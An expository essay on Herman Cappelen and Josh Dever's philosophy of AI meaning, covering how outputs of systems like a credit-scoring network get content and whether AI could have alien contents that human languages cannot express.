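# Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever on whether AI systems have alien contents

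## What makes an AI system's output mean something?

Herman Cappelen, of the University of Hong Kong, and Josh Dever, of the University of Texas at Austin, are philosophers of language who study what the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) systems mean. A hospital takes a program's label on a scan to mean that a tumour is malignant, and a bank takes a number to mean that a customer is a poor risk. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes such interpretations correct. They also ask whether an AI system could have alien content, which humans do not have and cannot express in their languages. They turned to that question after working out how an output could have ordinary human content.

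Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, build that earlier account around a fictional bank customer, Lucie. She applies for a mortgage online, and the bank turns her down within minutes because a program called SmartCredit has given her a very poor credit score of 550. No employee takes part in the decision. SmartCredit is a neural network, made up of many small units that each take in numbers, do a simple calculation and pass a number on. Its makers gave it the records of past customers with the right answers, rather than rules about creditworthiness, and an automatic procedure adjusted the connections between the units until the network's answers came close to the right ones.

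Lucie wants to know what the output 550 means. The bank can tell her that it is an assessment of her creditworthiness. She then asks what makes it mean that, since the same digits could give a house number or the weight of a parcel. She also wants reasons for the score that have content of their own, like those a loan officer might give ("you missed two payments last year"), rather than a long list of multiplications.

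The bank's reply gives her the *content* of the output. Content is what a sentence, thought or output says or is about. The bank hasn't told her which facts give the output that content, which is what *metasemantics* explains. That explanation would still be missing if SmartCredit printed English. Cappelen and Dever (2024) point out in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that a system can print "Lucie is high risk" without its output meaning that Lucie is high risk. It takes a further, controversial argument to show that the output means what those words mean when a person uses them. Anyone who refuses a loan or orders an operation because of an output has already assumed that some such argument succeeds.

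*Externalism* is the view that content depends partly on history, surroundings and community, and not only on what happens inside the speaker or system. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever compare inspecting a network to find its content with looking for the value of money through a microscope. The microscope shows fibres and ink, but a banknote has its value because of who issued it and because other people will accept it. A forger's perfect copy has the same fibres and ink but lacks that history. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a well-known argument for externalism in the case of names. A man who can say nothing about Richard Feynman except that he is a physicist still refers to Feynman when he uses the name, even though nothing in his head singles Feynman out, because the name reached him through a chain of speakers that leads back to Feynman.

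If externalism is right, we should not expect to discover that SmartCredit's output is about creditworthiness by examining only the network's connections. Someone who looks only there and finds nothing familiar may conclude that the network has no content, or that it has what Cappelen and Dever call "wildly alien contents". The book lists the belief in alien contents among the wrong reactions to opaque networks.

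### Removing the human details

Existing externalist theories do not fit SmartCredit because philosophers made them for people. On Kripke's account, a name starts with a baptism, in which somebody picks out an object and intends to name it. Later speakers each intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. SmartCredit picks nothing out in this sense and, as far as anyone knows, intends nothing. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the theories are too narrow, rather than that SmartCredit's outputs are meaningless. In their view, the theories include facts about human psychology that meaning never required.

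Cappelen and Dever's remedy is *anthropocentric abstraction*, which means removing the human details from a theory of meaning so that it can also cover machines. For each detail, one asks what role it played in the theory and whether something else could play that role. They later summed this up as replacing human-specific details with "tools that are more broadly applicable". A theory stripped of too many details will assign content to thermostats and puddles, so each step of the abstraction needs a reason for stopping where it does.

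Cappelen and Dever try the method on three parts of SmartCredit's message. If the output means that Lucie is high risk, something must connect it to the property of being high risk, something must connect it to Lucie, and something must apply the property to her.

They adapt Kripke's theory to explain which property the output is about. His theory also covers words for kinds, such as "gold". People introduce the word using samples, and it then stands for whatever kind the samples belong to, even if everybody's beliefs about gold are mistaken. The event or process that first links an expression to the thing it is about is its *anchoring*. Training anchors SmartCredit's output. The makers supplied past cases with labels that marked some customers as high risk, and the training procedure corrected the network wherever its answers differed from the labels. The labelled cases serve as the samples,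 and the output is about the property that the labels marked. Later outputs keep this content because they come from the same trained network, much as later speakers inherit a name.

An account of this kind allows for error, as any theory of meaning must. Suppose that SmartCredit relies on frequent changes of address, because past customers who moved often tended to default. If the network's inner workings alone determined the content, 550 might mean that Lucie has moved often, which might be true. On the Kripkean account, it means that she is high risk. If Lucie is a reliable payer whose employer keeps relocating her, the output is false, as she would tell the bank.

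However, the account faces the same difficulty as Kripke's. A sample of gold is also a sample of metal, and a set of labelled customers always shares more than one property. The customers labelled "high risk" may also be the ones whom one suspicious loan officer disliked. The training data narrows down what the output could be about, but may leave more than one candidate.

Reference to Lucie needs a different treatment, since SmartCredit may contain no name for her, only a file. Here Cappelen and Dever draw on Gareth Evans and François Recanati. Evans used the history of the name "Madagascar", which Al-Khalfa retells in *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge* (2025). The name once referred to part of the African mainland, and it came to refer to the island after Marco Polo misunderstood it. If reference simply followed the chain of speakers back to its beginning, the name would still refer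 to the mainland. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information its users associate with it, and nearly everything people now associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island. Recanati's theory of mental files rests on a similar idea. A thinker keeps a file on each thing, and the file is about the thing the thinker is getting information from, whether or not that information is accurate.

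If the file doesn't have to be in a mind, the bank's file on Lucie qualifies. Her earnings, her debts and her answers on the form are the main causes of what it contains, so the file is about her, and so is the score that SmartCredit computes from it. If a clerk enters a stranger's unpaid bill by mistake, the file is still about Lucie but now contains a falsehood about her. If such mistakes continued until almost everything in the file came from the stranger, its reference would at some point shift, as the reference of "Madagascar" did. The theory sets no exact point for this, which seems right, because by then the bank's staff would be unsure whose file they had.

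A list containing Lucie and the property of being high risk is neither true nor false. A statement requires something to apply the property to her, which philosophers call predication. Scott Soames and Peter Hanks each explain predication as an act. On their accounts, to judge that Lucie is high risk is to predicate the property of her, which Hanks likens to sorting her into a group. The proposition that she is high risk is a type of predicative act. But SmartCredit may be unable to perform such a mental act.

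Cappelen and Dever therefore turn to function, using teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain content by what a state or mechanism is for. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is the function of every heart, even one that fails to do it. Similarly, an output could predicate a property of someone because that is its function, with no mental act behind it. Biological functions come from natural selection, which SmartCredit has not gone through, but it has other sources of function. Its makers designed it to sort applicants, training preserved the settings that sorted them well, and the bank keeps it running for that purpose.

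None of the three applications comes from Ruth Millikan, the philosopher best known for teleosemantics, or David Lewis, a central figure in the theory of interpretation. The book names Millikan only in passing. Cappelen and Dever say they endorse none of the frameworks they adapt. The applications show that a theory can still assign a content to SmartCredit's output without its human details, and a reader who rejects Evans on names can accept this and try it with another theory. In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever do accept metasemantic pluralism, the view that there is more than one way of fixing content. Without it, it would be odd to use training data to fix the content of one part of a message, the source of a file for another, and function for the rest.

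### Whose knowledge counts

Theories abstracted in other ways would give SmartCredit's outputs different contents, so Cappelen and Dever need a principle for choosing among them. A *meta-metasemantics* is an account of why certain facts and not others fix content, and they later use one to judge theories of alien content as well. They start from a proposal by Timothy Williamson.

Donald Davidson had held that the correct interpretation of speakers is, roughly, the one that makes them mostly right. Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, defended a different principle, on which reference maximizes knowledge instead of truth. The difference shows in a case that Cappelen and Dever retell with the names Alex, Bea and Ceres. Alex sees Bea, a stranger, standing some way off. Going by her face, he forms a detailed picture of her character and her past,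 all of it wrong. By pure coincidence the whole picture fits Ceres, whom Alex has never seen or heard of. (Al-Khalfa quotes Williamson's own version, where the three are Emanuel, Celia and Elsie.)

Suppose Alex accepts twenty sentences from this picture, each beginning with "she", and also "she is standing in front of me". If "she" refers to Ceres, all but the last are true, whereas if it refers to Bea, only the last is true. A principle that maximizes truth therefore selects Ceres, which is absurd, since Alex is plainly talking about the woman he is looking at. A principle that maximizes knowledge selects Bea, because Alex knows that Bea is standing in front of him, while the twenty sentences would be true of Ceres only by luck and so would not count as knowledge.

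Williamson's principle concerns the knowledge of the person being interpreted, here Alex. But SmartCredit may have no beliefs and therefore no knowledge, in which case no interpretation would attribute any knowledge to it. Cappelen and Dever suggest that AI systems may be less possessors of knowledge than "tools for the expansion of *our* knowledge", so they switch to the interpreter's knowledge. Under *interpreter's knowledge maximization*, we should prefer the metasemantics that gives the most knowledge to the people interpreting the system. If SmartCredit is reliable about credit risk, a bank that takes its outputs to be about credit risk will learn a good deal about its customers. A bank that took them to be about the customers' height would form mostly false beliefs, with an occasional true one by accident.

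Williamson ties his principle to a theory of mind in which knowing is the central mental state. This gives him a reason to think that a thinker's own knowledge helps to fix what the thinker's words mean. That reason does not extend to somebody else's knowledge, so Cappelen and Dever need another one for the switch. The natural candidate is that people build systems like SmartCredit to find things out. This is plausible for a credit scorer, but less clear for a system that nobody built to inform anyone.

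### Bitcoin speculators and the choice of score

The principle is needed when the details of training don't settle the content. SmartCredit's answers are in effect probabilities, and measuring how far a probability is from the truth requires a score. Several scores are in use, and they penalize the same mistakes by different amounts.

Cappelen and Dever's example involves bitcoin speculators. Take one who is in fact high risk, and suppose that SmartCredit assigns a probability of only 0.01 to the speculator's being high risk. The Brier score penalizes the squared distance from the truth. The distance is 0.99 for the class "high risk" and again 0.99 for the class "not high risk", so the penalty is 2 × 0.99², or 1.9602. The logarithmic score takes the negative logarithm of the probability that went to the truth, which in base 10 gives a penalty of 2. Now let the network be even more confidently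 wrong and assign 0.001. The Brier penalty rises slightly, to 1.996002, while the logarithmic penalty goes from 2 to 3. (The Brier formula printed in the book has one term per case, which would give 0.9801 and 0.998001. The book's figures sum over both classes. For two classes this only doubles every penalty and leaves all comparisons as they were.)

To see how this could affect meaning, suppose that an output expresses whichever property gives the network the lowest total penalty. This is a natural way to say what training has anchored, since training works by reducing penalties. Suppose also that there are two candidate properties, being high risk and being overborrowed (having too much ordinary debt). They coincide for all the bank's applicants except five, who are high risk but not overborrowed: the speculator, and four people with unstable incomes and few debts. SmartCredit gives each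 of the four a probability of 0.8. The four are invented for illustration, but the speculator's two probabilities come from the book.

| Probability for the speculator | Property expressed | Total Brier penalty | Total logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | high risk | 2.28 | 2.39 |
| 0.01 | overborrowed | 5.12 | 2.80 |
| 0.001 | high risk | 2.32 | 3.39 |
| 0.001 | overborrowed | 5.12 | 2.80 |

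At 0.01 both scores favour "high risk". At 0.001 the Brier score still does, by a wide margin, but the logarithmic score favours "overborrowed", because one very confident mistake outweighs four good answers. The same network would then be about credit risk by the Brier score and about debt by the logarithmic score. Statistics does not settle which score to use, since both reward a forecaster for reporting honest probabilities and both have legitimate uses.

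Under interpreter's knowledge maximization, the output is supposed to have whichever meaning gives the bank more knowledge. If the bank takes the outputs to be about high risk, it will be right about the four applicants with unstable incomes and wrong about the speculator. If it takes them to be about overborrowing, it will be right only about the speculator. Provided that SmartCredit is reliable enough for the four correct beliefs to count as knowledge, the bank knows more on the first reading, so the output means "high risk" and the logarithmic score is the wrong guide to its content here. With ten such speculators among the applicants, the output would instead be about overborrowing. Its meaning would then depend in part on who applies for loans, which an externalist can accept but Lucie might find surprising.

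The knowledge is easy to count in this example, but Al-Khalfa shows that it isn't always, using the version of the principle that concerns the speaker's own knowledge. A man meets a butcher, Jones, at the market. The next day he sees Smith raking leaves, mistakes him for Jones, and accepts the sentence "Jones is raking leaves". "Jones" still names the butcher. Al-Khalfa lists eight sentences that the man accepts and counts those that express something he knows. There are four if "Jones" names the butcher and six if it names Smith, so the principle gives the wrong man. Counting the known facts instead gives the right one, four to two. But in a fuller version of the case, where the man can also call the butcher "that guy", the facts are tied at seven each, because the man now has other sentences that express the facts about the butcher. The two methods also give different results in the Madagascar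 case. Counting facts gives the right reference when Marco Polo has just arrived on the island, and counting sentences gives it when he has lived there into old age.

These results do not refute Cappelen and Dever, who count different people's knowledge. They also use the principle to choose between theories, whereas Al-Khalfa tests it as a theory of how names refer. But the results do show that "the most knowledge" is undefined without a way of counting knowledge. Suppose the bank using SmartCredit took 550 to mean only that the network had computed the number 550. The bank would never be wrong, and it would gain one small piece of knowledge from every output. Ruling out this reading requires giving more weight to knowledge that matters to the people who acquire it. What an output means then depends on what its interpreters care about as well as on what they can learn.

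The labelled cases, the source of Lucie's file and the purpose of the system may together explain why 550 is a statement about her credit risk. But none of them is a reason to think that she will fail to repay, and at the end of *Making AI Intelligible* she still doesn't have the justification for her score that she asked for.

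## Why might an AI have contents that no human language can express?

In the fourth chapter of *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever reject the view that AI systems have "wildly alien contents". On that view, a network's output stands for whatever property its calculations respond to, perhaps a list of thousands of unrelated alternatives that no human could state or understand. Others expect engineers to find ordinary human contents inside the network once they have better tools, such as programs that picture what a given unit responds to. Cappelen and Dever are externalists, and they call both views, along with scepticism about content, "the wrong way to think about the problem of AI content" because their proponents all look for content inside the network.

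This argument shows that an unintelligible network is not in itself evidence of alien contents, but it leaves open whether surroundings and society could give an output such a content. Elsewhere in the book, Cappelen and Dever sound much more sympathetic to the idea of alien contents. They write that "the aliens are already among us" and complain that the aliens of science fiction mostly express familiar thoughts in an odd way. Several of their examples involve systems that respond to something nobody can put into words.

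### What StopSignDetector tracks

StopSignDetector is an imaginary network for self-driving cars, trained on photographs labeled by whether they showed a stop sign. A red light blinks when the network reaches a certain state. The example matters most in the last chapter of *Making AI Intelligible*, where Cappelen and Dever answer what they call the "No-Content-Just-Evidence" view. On that view, there is no need to suppose that the light means anything. Because the detector is reliable, a blink is evidence of a stop sign, as wet pavement is evidence of rain, and that evidence is all a driver needs.

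Cappelen and Dever doubt that anyone is entitled to call the network a reliable detector of stop signs. It receives a long list of numbers for the pixels of a photograph, and whether the light comes on depends on an enormously complicated relation among those numbers, a structural property they call S. They think S is almost certainly too complicated for any human mind to grasp and possibly for any human language to express, though they joke that we can now express it with the letter S. Training shows only that most of the photographs labelled as stop signs had S and most of the others lacked it. Two networks trained on the same photographs can respond to different properties that happen to coincide on those photographs. Researchers can also ruin a network's performance with *adversarial perturbations*, which are small changes to an image, such as a few pieces of coloured tape or a layer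 of altered pixels that the eye cannot detect. After such a change, a picture of a stop sign may no longer have S.

This argument against reliability is weaker than it sounds. Engineers can test the detector on new photographs, and a long run of correct answers is some reason to expect more, whatever property produces them. The perturbations mainly show that somebody can break the connection on purpose. Cappelen and Dever admit that they have no conclusive argument, and they suspect that a complete theory of evidence would be close to a theory of content.

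Cappelen and Dever's remarks about error are more persuasive. As with SmartCredit and the changes of address, a light that stays dark in front of a taped stop sign is wrong only if it was supposed to indicate stop signs rather than S.

The book depends on this distinction between what a network tracks internally and what its output means. StopSignDetector tracks S, but on the Kripkean account its light is about stop signs, because the labels marked stop signs. Similarly, a woman may recognise her brother from far away by something in his walk that she could not describe, but when she says "here he comes" she still means her brother. So an inexpressible property in a system's workings does not give its output an inexpressible content. Anyone who believes in alien contents has to explain how such a property could become what the output means.

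### Programs that change their own categories

Two other examples in *Making AI Intelligible* come closer to explaining why an AI might have such contents. In one, programmers train a network to detect cancer, then let it search new cases for patterns and adjust its own categories. Eventually its classifications conflict with many of the original labels. The network may have become better than the doctors at finding cancer, or it may now be detecting some useless feature of blood chemistry. Or "cancer" may be a confused category that groups different conditions together and separates similar ones, and the network may have found a better category for which medicine has no word.

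It is then unclear whether the program's output means, falsely, that certain patients have cancer or, truly, that they have the other condition. The labels support the first reading, but the program has since moved away from them. On Kripke's theory, the answer depends on whether the later uses preserved the reference of the earlier ones, but the program may have no intentions that could settle this. Cappelen and Dever leave the question open. They find it plausible that many such cases have no settled answer yet, and that people will settle them by how they come to treat these systems. They also point out that a human researcher who kept saying "cancer" while his research drifted would raise the same puzzle.

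The other example is a program that helps a bank decide on loans. At first its programmer trains it to predict which applicants will default. Then he realises that some mistakes cost more than others, so he penalises it by the amount of money lost. Suppose it now turns away ten small borrowers who would have repaid, to avoid one very large default. It has become worse at detecting defaults in general but better at detecting costly ones, and Cappelen and Dever suggest that its "yes" and "no" have changed their meaning. Finally, because the programmer doubts his own understanding of finance, he gives the program only the bank's overall financial state as feedback and lets it find its own patterns. Profits rise, but when the head of the bank asks what the program looks for in an application, the programmer cannot say.

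Training rewarded the program for choosing loans that improve the bank's finances, but Cappelen and Dever argue that this doesn't fully describe what the program looks for. They compare it to a human adviser who studies the bank's records and then chooses loans with great success. If he says only that he looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances, he is leaving something out. He must be looking for some property P, and the bank's finances are his reason for looking for P. They add that a program could revise the score by which it judges itself, guided by a higher score, which it might revise in turn. A description of its goal would then become more abstract and less informative at every step. They say that goals that change in this way may make a system "fundamentally uninterpretable".

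This is hard to reconcile with what Cappelen and Dever say about SmartCredit, where the labels fixed the content, whatever clues the network used. The bank's finances have the same role for the loan program as the labels had for SmartCredit, so they should fix the content of the program's "yes", and P should be only another inner clue, like S. The adviser example doesn't show otherwise. The bank asked him what he looks for, and his "yes" could still mean "this loan will do us good" even if he keeps P secret.

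A difference between the cases, however, may help Cappelen and Dever. People sorted the photographs for StopSignDetector and the old credit records for SmartCredit, so the outputs could get their meaning from those samples. Nobody sorted any applications for the final version of the loan program. The more of this sorting people leave to a system, the less their own categories determine its contents.

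### From an unnamed cause to an unreadable map

In their later paper, Cappelen and Dever claim only that AI systems *could* have alien contents, and they describe existing systems as "fundamentally different, but not alien". They also accept that many systems need human contents to be useful at all. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether a tumour is malignant has already put the question in human terms. Alien contents become more plausible when people ask a system to find something they can't yet describe.

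Suppose people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system everything they have, including medical records, weather patterns, court rulings, social media posts and the movements of cars. The system finds a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may be a disease that nobody had noticed, in which case people lack only a name for it. Or it may cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people would struggle even to say what sort of thing it is.

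The system in this example still has a lot in common with us. The patients and the birds are familiar objects, and the system sorts them in a familiar way, into those that have the factor and those that don't. In logical terms, it has a predicate, and only the predicate's meaning is new. People might learn that meaning from examples. If they learned which things have the factor but still couldn't see what those things had in common, they could use the most similar category of their own.

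Cappelen and Dever mention a precedent from the history of science. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientific revolutions change the meanings of words, and physicists before Einstein perhaps could not fully express what "mass" means in relativity theory. But physicists did learn the new meaning, so the precedent shows only that a content can be inexpressible in the languages people speak at a given time, not that it can be inexpressible forever. The lifespan example supports alien contents only in this weaker sense.

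Their next example is a system that makes maps. A map need not have anything like names or predicates, or words such as "not" and "every", so the shared logical category is already gone. The system then redesigns its own methods to represent its surroundings better. It adopts projections that no human cartographer would find natural, then a non-Euclidean geometry, and then a topology (a bare scheme of which points lie near which) too weak to separate every pair of points. It stops representing distance separately from time and political relations, and each symbol comes to depend on all the others. People might eventually be unable to recognise the result as a map or even as a representation.

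At the start of this process, we and the system share a subject matter (the places and things it maps) and the purpose of representing them. By the end, it is hard to say what would show that the system still represents those places and things. Cappelen and Dever can describe the early changes because human mathematicians have studied strange geometries and weak topologies. They can say only that nobody could understand the last stage, and that would also be true of a machine that had broken down.

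The remaining example is GPT-3, a language model that was current when they wrote the paper. Its output is grammatical English, but like a printed "Lucie is high risk", it may not mean what it would mean in English. If its output means anything, the words could express contents that have no *truth conditions*, the conditions the world must meet for a sentence to be true. Its sentences might instead express constraints on probabilities. A person may do something similar by saying "it will probably rain", if this is a proposal, which others can accept or refuse, to treat rain as more likely than not. Or each sentence might update a sort of scoreboard, as remarks in a conversation update what the speakers take for granted, though GPT-3's scoreboard would be of a kind that people don't keep.

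In that case, GPT-3 would share our words and their order, which would mislead us by making its output look easy to read. But GPT-3 also acquired its words from text that people wrote, which gives an externalist a reason to think that the words have kept their ordinary meanings. The example shows that English output could conceivably have an alien content, but it is not evidence that GPT-3's output did.

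### Can there be a language that nobody could translate?

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we cannot make sense of a wholly untranslatable language. The paper on alien content cites another of his 1973 essays, "Radical Interpretation", which develops W. V. Quine's idea of translating an unknown language from scratch. The interpreter starts from the sentences that speakers hold true and, following Davidson's principle, translates them so that the speakers come out mostly right. A follower of Quine and Davidson might object that this method always produces some translation, so no content could be alien.

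Davidson gives a fuller argument in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. He begins with a quick version, on which any evidence that a creature's noises can't be translated is equally evidence that they aren't speech. He finds this unsatisfactory because it merely stipulates that a language must be translatable, though he thinks that conclusion is true. He then points out that speech requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, which we could hardly attribute to speakers without translating their words.

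If translatability doesn't make an activity a language, something else must. Davidson considers two suggestions. The first is that a language organises the world. He objects that one can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it, so anyone who says that aliens organise the world differently must already be able to pick out the things they arrange. The second is that a language fits experience. A theory that fitted all possible evidence would simply be true, so an alien language would be one that was "largely true but not translatable". Davidson replies that we don't understand truth independently of translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence, a statement like "'La neige est blanche' is true if and only if snow is white". The words after "if and only if" translate the French sentence, so we can't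 write such statements for a language we can't translate.

The argument counts against the unreadable map and the alien reading of GPT-3, but not against the lifespan system. Davidson allows that one language may have predicates with no matching predicate in another. People can make sense of such a mismatch when it is local, because they can use the rest of the two languages to say which objects are in question.

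Cappelen and Dever offer two replies, both of which they say work "even from within the Quine-Davidson framework". One is that the method may produce no translation. We might recognise that a creature acts on beliefs and desires and sorts objects into kinds, yet find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. They are right about a single category, but Davidson has already granted that. Extending the point to a whole language assumes what he disputes, that we could credit the creature with finely distinguished beliefs without being able to say what it believes.

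Cappelen and Dever consider the other reply more important. An AI system may have no beliefs, desires or knowledge, in which case the method cannot be applied to it. This reply fails within Davidson's framework, since he would infer that the system has no language. The reply depends on the view, which they defended in their book, that an output can have content without a mind behind it. A reader who accepts this view for SmartCredit can accept it here too. But SmartCredit's content was human because it came from people's labels and purposes, so alien content would need another source. The reply also covers fewer systems if Cappelen and Dever are right in their later view that language models have beliefs and desires.

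A better answer to Davidson is that his argument concerns what an interpreter could find out. He concludes that "we could not be in a position to judge" that others have radically different concepts. A parrot is in no position to judge that a mortgage contract means something, but the contract still means something. Tarski's requirement doesn't rule out meanings we can't translate, because it calls for a translation into the language in which the theory of truth is stated, and that language need not be ours. Davidson imagines a speaker of Saturnian, which we can translate, who translates Plutonian, which we can't. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. This is a good question about our evidence, but Plutonian could be meaningful even if we couldn't know.

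### Contents that the interpreter cannot grasp

Cappelen and Dever's own principle of interpreter's knowledge maximization may be a greater threat to alien contents than Davidson's argument. People cannot know what they cannot grasp. Suppose that the lifespan system flags a patient. Its output might mean that the patient has the alien factor, or that the patient is likely to die early. Doctors who read it as a warning of early death learn something. If they try to read it as a statement about the factor, they cannot form the belief, so they learn nothing. The principle therefore selects the early-death reading, and it will select a reading in human terms whenever people can learn anything from an output that way.

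One could count knowledge more generously. The doctors can believe that the patient has "whatever factor the system has found", and if they know that this factor shortens lives, they can still infer the danger. Counted this way, the alien reading gives them at least as much knowledge as its rival. One could also count the knowledge they would gain later, after learning the new category from examples. This would favour the better category in the cancer case, and the output would already mean something its readers don't understand. If only present knowledge counts, the meaning of the output changes when they learn the category, even though the program hasn't changed. But counting future knowledge allows only contents that people can eventually learn, which excludes the map that nobody will ever read.

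But the interpreter need not be human. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever say that AI systems, if they have interests, might interpret each other by principles that increase their own knowledge or power. The best interpretation of an output for another machine could then be an alien content, even if a human content would serve a bank better. They also discuss the theory of the extended mind, which says that a device someone relies on can be part of their mind. If the theory is right, people who rely on AI systems can have contents they could not have without them, but those contents would no longer be alien to them.

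In the later paper, Cappelen and Dever still offer the switch to the interpreter's knowledge as one way of adapting the theory of content to AI systems, and they don't discuss the difficulty. As an alternative, they mention looking for a more general way of keeping track of evidence, with human knowledge as one form and some state of the AI system as another. If that state also counted, an output could have a content that no human could grasp.

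## How could people recognise and understand alien contents?

A translation pairs a foreign sentence with one of ours that has the same content. If an AI system's output has an alien content, no sentence of ours has that content, so nobody can translate the output. Cappelen and Dever suggest two alternatives. *Bridging* means pairing the alien content with a human content that corresponds to it but is not the same. *Integration* means acquiring the alien content, so that human words come to express it.

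### Bridging

People can understand each other without sharing exactly the same contents. The logician Gottlob Frege thought two speakers were unlikely to attach exactly the same sense to a name but could communicate if their senses were similar. Doctors could likewise treat the lifespan system's factor as a kind of infection, if that is the closest category they have.

Contents can also share parts. A description of a painting, for example, captures only some of what the painting shows. If an alien content is richer than human contents, people might grasp the part that overlaps with their own. If it is poorer, because the system draws fewer distinctions than people do, people can pair it with a group of their own contents or with one typical member of the group.

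Both methods require knowing enough about the alien content to see what it resembles or contains. For harder cases, Cappelen and Dever turn to disagreements among philosophers about what kind of contents human speech has. They imagine two communities, each with the contents that a different theory describes, and ask how the two could talk to each other.

In one community, speakers are as expressivists describe them, and their utterances express states of mind as "ouch" expresses pain. In the other, utterances describe the world. "Ouch" is neither true nor false, so no description of the world has the same content. But "I am in pain" reports the state that "ouch" expresses, so a listener who hears "ouch" as "I am in pain" will know what is wrong and why the speaker has just dropped a hot pan. The pairing doesn't preserve everything, since it makes sense to reply "that's false" to "I am in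 pain" but not to "ouch".

The other pair of communities is based on David Lewis's view that the content of a thought is a property the thinker ascribes to herself. If Ann and Bob both say "I am hungry", their utterances have the same content, the property of being hungry. A listener whose contents are all propositions can pair Ann's utterance with the proposition that Ann is hungry, since Ann is right to ascribe the property to herself only if that proposition is true. In the other direction, one can pair any proposition with the property of living in a world where it is true. Pairing utterances with propositions also loses something, because Ann and Bob expressed the same content but the listener ends up with two different propositions.

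Cappelen and Dever call the result "communication*", with an asterisk because it resembles communication but isn't strictly communication. They pair contents that have the same role. For example, "ouch" and "I am in pain" both help to explain what the speaker does, and both change what a listener believes. We know the role of "ouch" because we have all been in pain, but we have no such knowledge of a machine that draws unreadable maps. We would first have to find out what its contents do and what makes them its contents.

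### Integration and the two kinds of deference

Suppose a system's red light flashes for some things and not for others, and people introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever it detects. If they use what Cappelen and Dever call *semantic deference*, "gloobish" means "having whatever feature this system detects", so the system is part of what the word means. If they use *metasemantic deference*, the system fixes the meaning without being part of it, so if the system detects a property P, "gloobish" means P.

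The sentence "this patient would have been gloobish even if nobody had built the system" is false under semantic deference, since there would then be no system to pick out a feature. Under metasemantic deference it may be true, because the patient could have had P anyway.

Semantic deference is easy, since anyone can stipulate a definition. Cappelen and Dever stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever a certain Greek phrase from the opening of the *Iliad* means. Someone who knows no Greek can use the word, but gains no more from it than from quoting the Greek. Only metasemantic deference would bring the alien content into our language.

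People defer in this way all the time. In an example of Hilary Putnam's, a man who can't tell elms from beeches still means elms by "elm", because he leaves it to others to say which trees are elms. Cappelen and Dever doubt that people could defer to an AI system like this. One reason is that deferring to somebody may partly consist in respecting them and thinking that they know more, and the system may know nothing. This doesn't seem a serious obstacle, since Putnam's man mainly has to accept correction, and a doctor can accept correction from a machine. Their other reason, which is harder to answer, is that deference passes on meanings among people because human languages work that way, and a language that works differently might not allow it.

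Here Cappelen and Dever use another of Lewis's ideas. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* explains, Lewis treats a language as a function from sentences to meanings. One such function pairs "snow is white" with the meaning that snow is white, and another pairs it with the meaning that grass is purple. Both functions exist in the abstract, so something has to make the first one our language. Lewis says a convention does this, by which he means a practice that benefits everyone who shares it, although a different practice might have served as well. On his account, as quoted in Matti Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages*, a population uses a language if its members have a convention of "truthfulness and trust" in it, which means that they try not to utter sentences that are false in that language and tend to believe the sentences that others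 utter.

The *actual-language relation* is whatever relation holds between a population and the language it uses. To acquire alien contents, people must come to stand in that relation to them, and they can't set out to do so without knowing what the relation is. If the system's contents depend on causal contact with other users of its language, people may only need to interact with it for a time. If the contents depend on conventions of truthfulness and trust, as Lewis proposes, Cappelen and Dever fear that integration may be impossible, because AI systems may be unable to take part in conventions. But if the system can't take part in conventions, its own conventions could not have given its outputs their contents. Lewis's account also assumes that sentences can be true, as Eklund points out, so it doesn't help with outputs that have no truth conditions.

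Even successful deference might bring little understanding. Putnam's man means elms by "elm" even though he can't recognise one. Similarly, a doctor might have a word for the alien factor while knowing only that the light flashes when it is present. Her language would then express a content that none of its speakers could grasp. If they came to grasp it, it would no longer be alien.

### Could an AI's contents be fixed in an alien way?

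Bridging and integration both again raise the metasemantic question of how contents are fixed. Cappelen and Dever think that an AI's metasemantics could itself be alien, differing in kind from that of humans. They first argue that metasemantic facts are contingent. Kripke's argument relies on our judgement that a name refers to the person at the start of its chain of uses. A community could instead ignore a name's history and apply it to whoever best fitted the speaker's description. Kripke's argument would fail for that community's language, and Cappelen and Dever conclude that an internalist theory would fit it.

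Eklund thinks this conclusion goes too far. Perhaps no creature can have thoughts without the right relations to its surroundings. Externalism would then be true of every language, even if facts inside the speakers determined which of their words had the same meaning. He grants that the details could vary between communities. This is enough for Cappelen and Dever's purpose, since an alien metasemantics could be externalist too.

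Cappelen and Dever's book looked for theories general enough to cover both people and machines. In their later paper, they accept that there may be no such theory, and they compare this to Lewis's puzzle about pain. Lewis imagined a madman whose pain is the same bodily state as ours but has bizarre causes and effects, and a Martian whose pain has the usual causes and effects but is a different bodily state. There may be no single explanation of why both are in pain, and likewise no single explanation of why human words and AI outputs both have content.

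Cappelen and Dever return to GPT-3 for a possible case. Its makers trained it largely on web pages from Common Crawl, a service that archives the web. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the way Common Crawl extracts and stores text may help determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white". They don't say how, and add that we may be unable to understand it fully. The archive did affect which sentences GPT-3 learned from. But a library's buying policy affects which books a student reads without changing what the words in them mean, and it is unclear why an archive should be different.

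Cappelen and Dever acknowledge a simpler possibility, that the conventions of English fix the meaning of GPT-3's sentences as they fix ours. Stone and Stojnić (2026) defend a view of this kind in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They argue that a proper theory of human language already applies "as is" to chatbots, because social conventions can give a sentence its meaning regardless of what happens inside the system that produces it. If they are right, a chatbot's English gives us no reason to look for an alien metasemantics. A system that invented its own notation would be a better candidate, since no human conventions would fix what the notation means.

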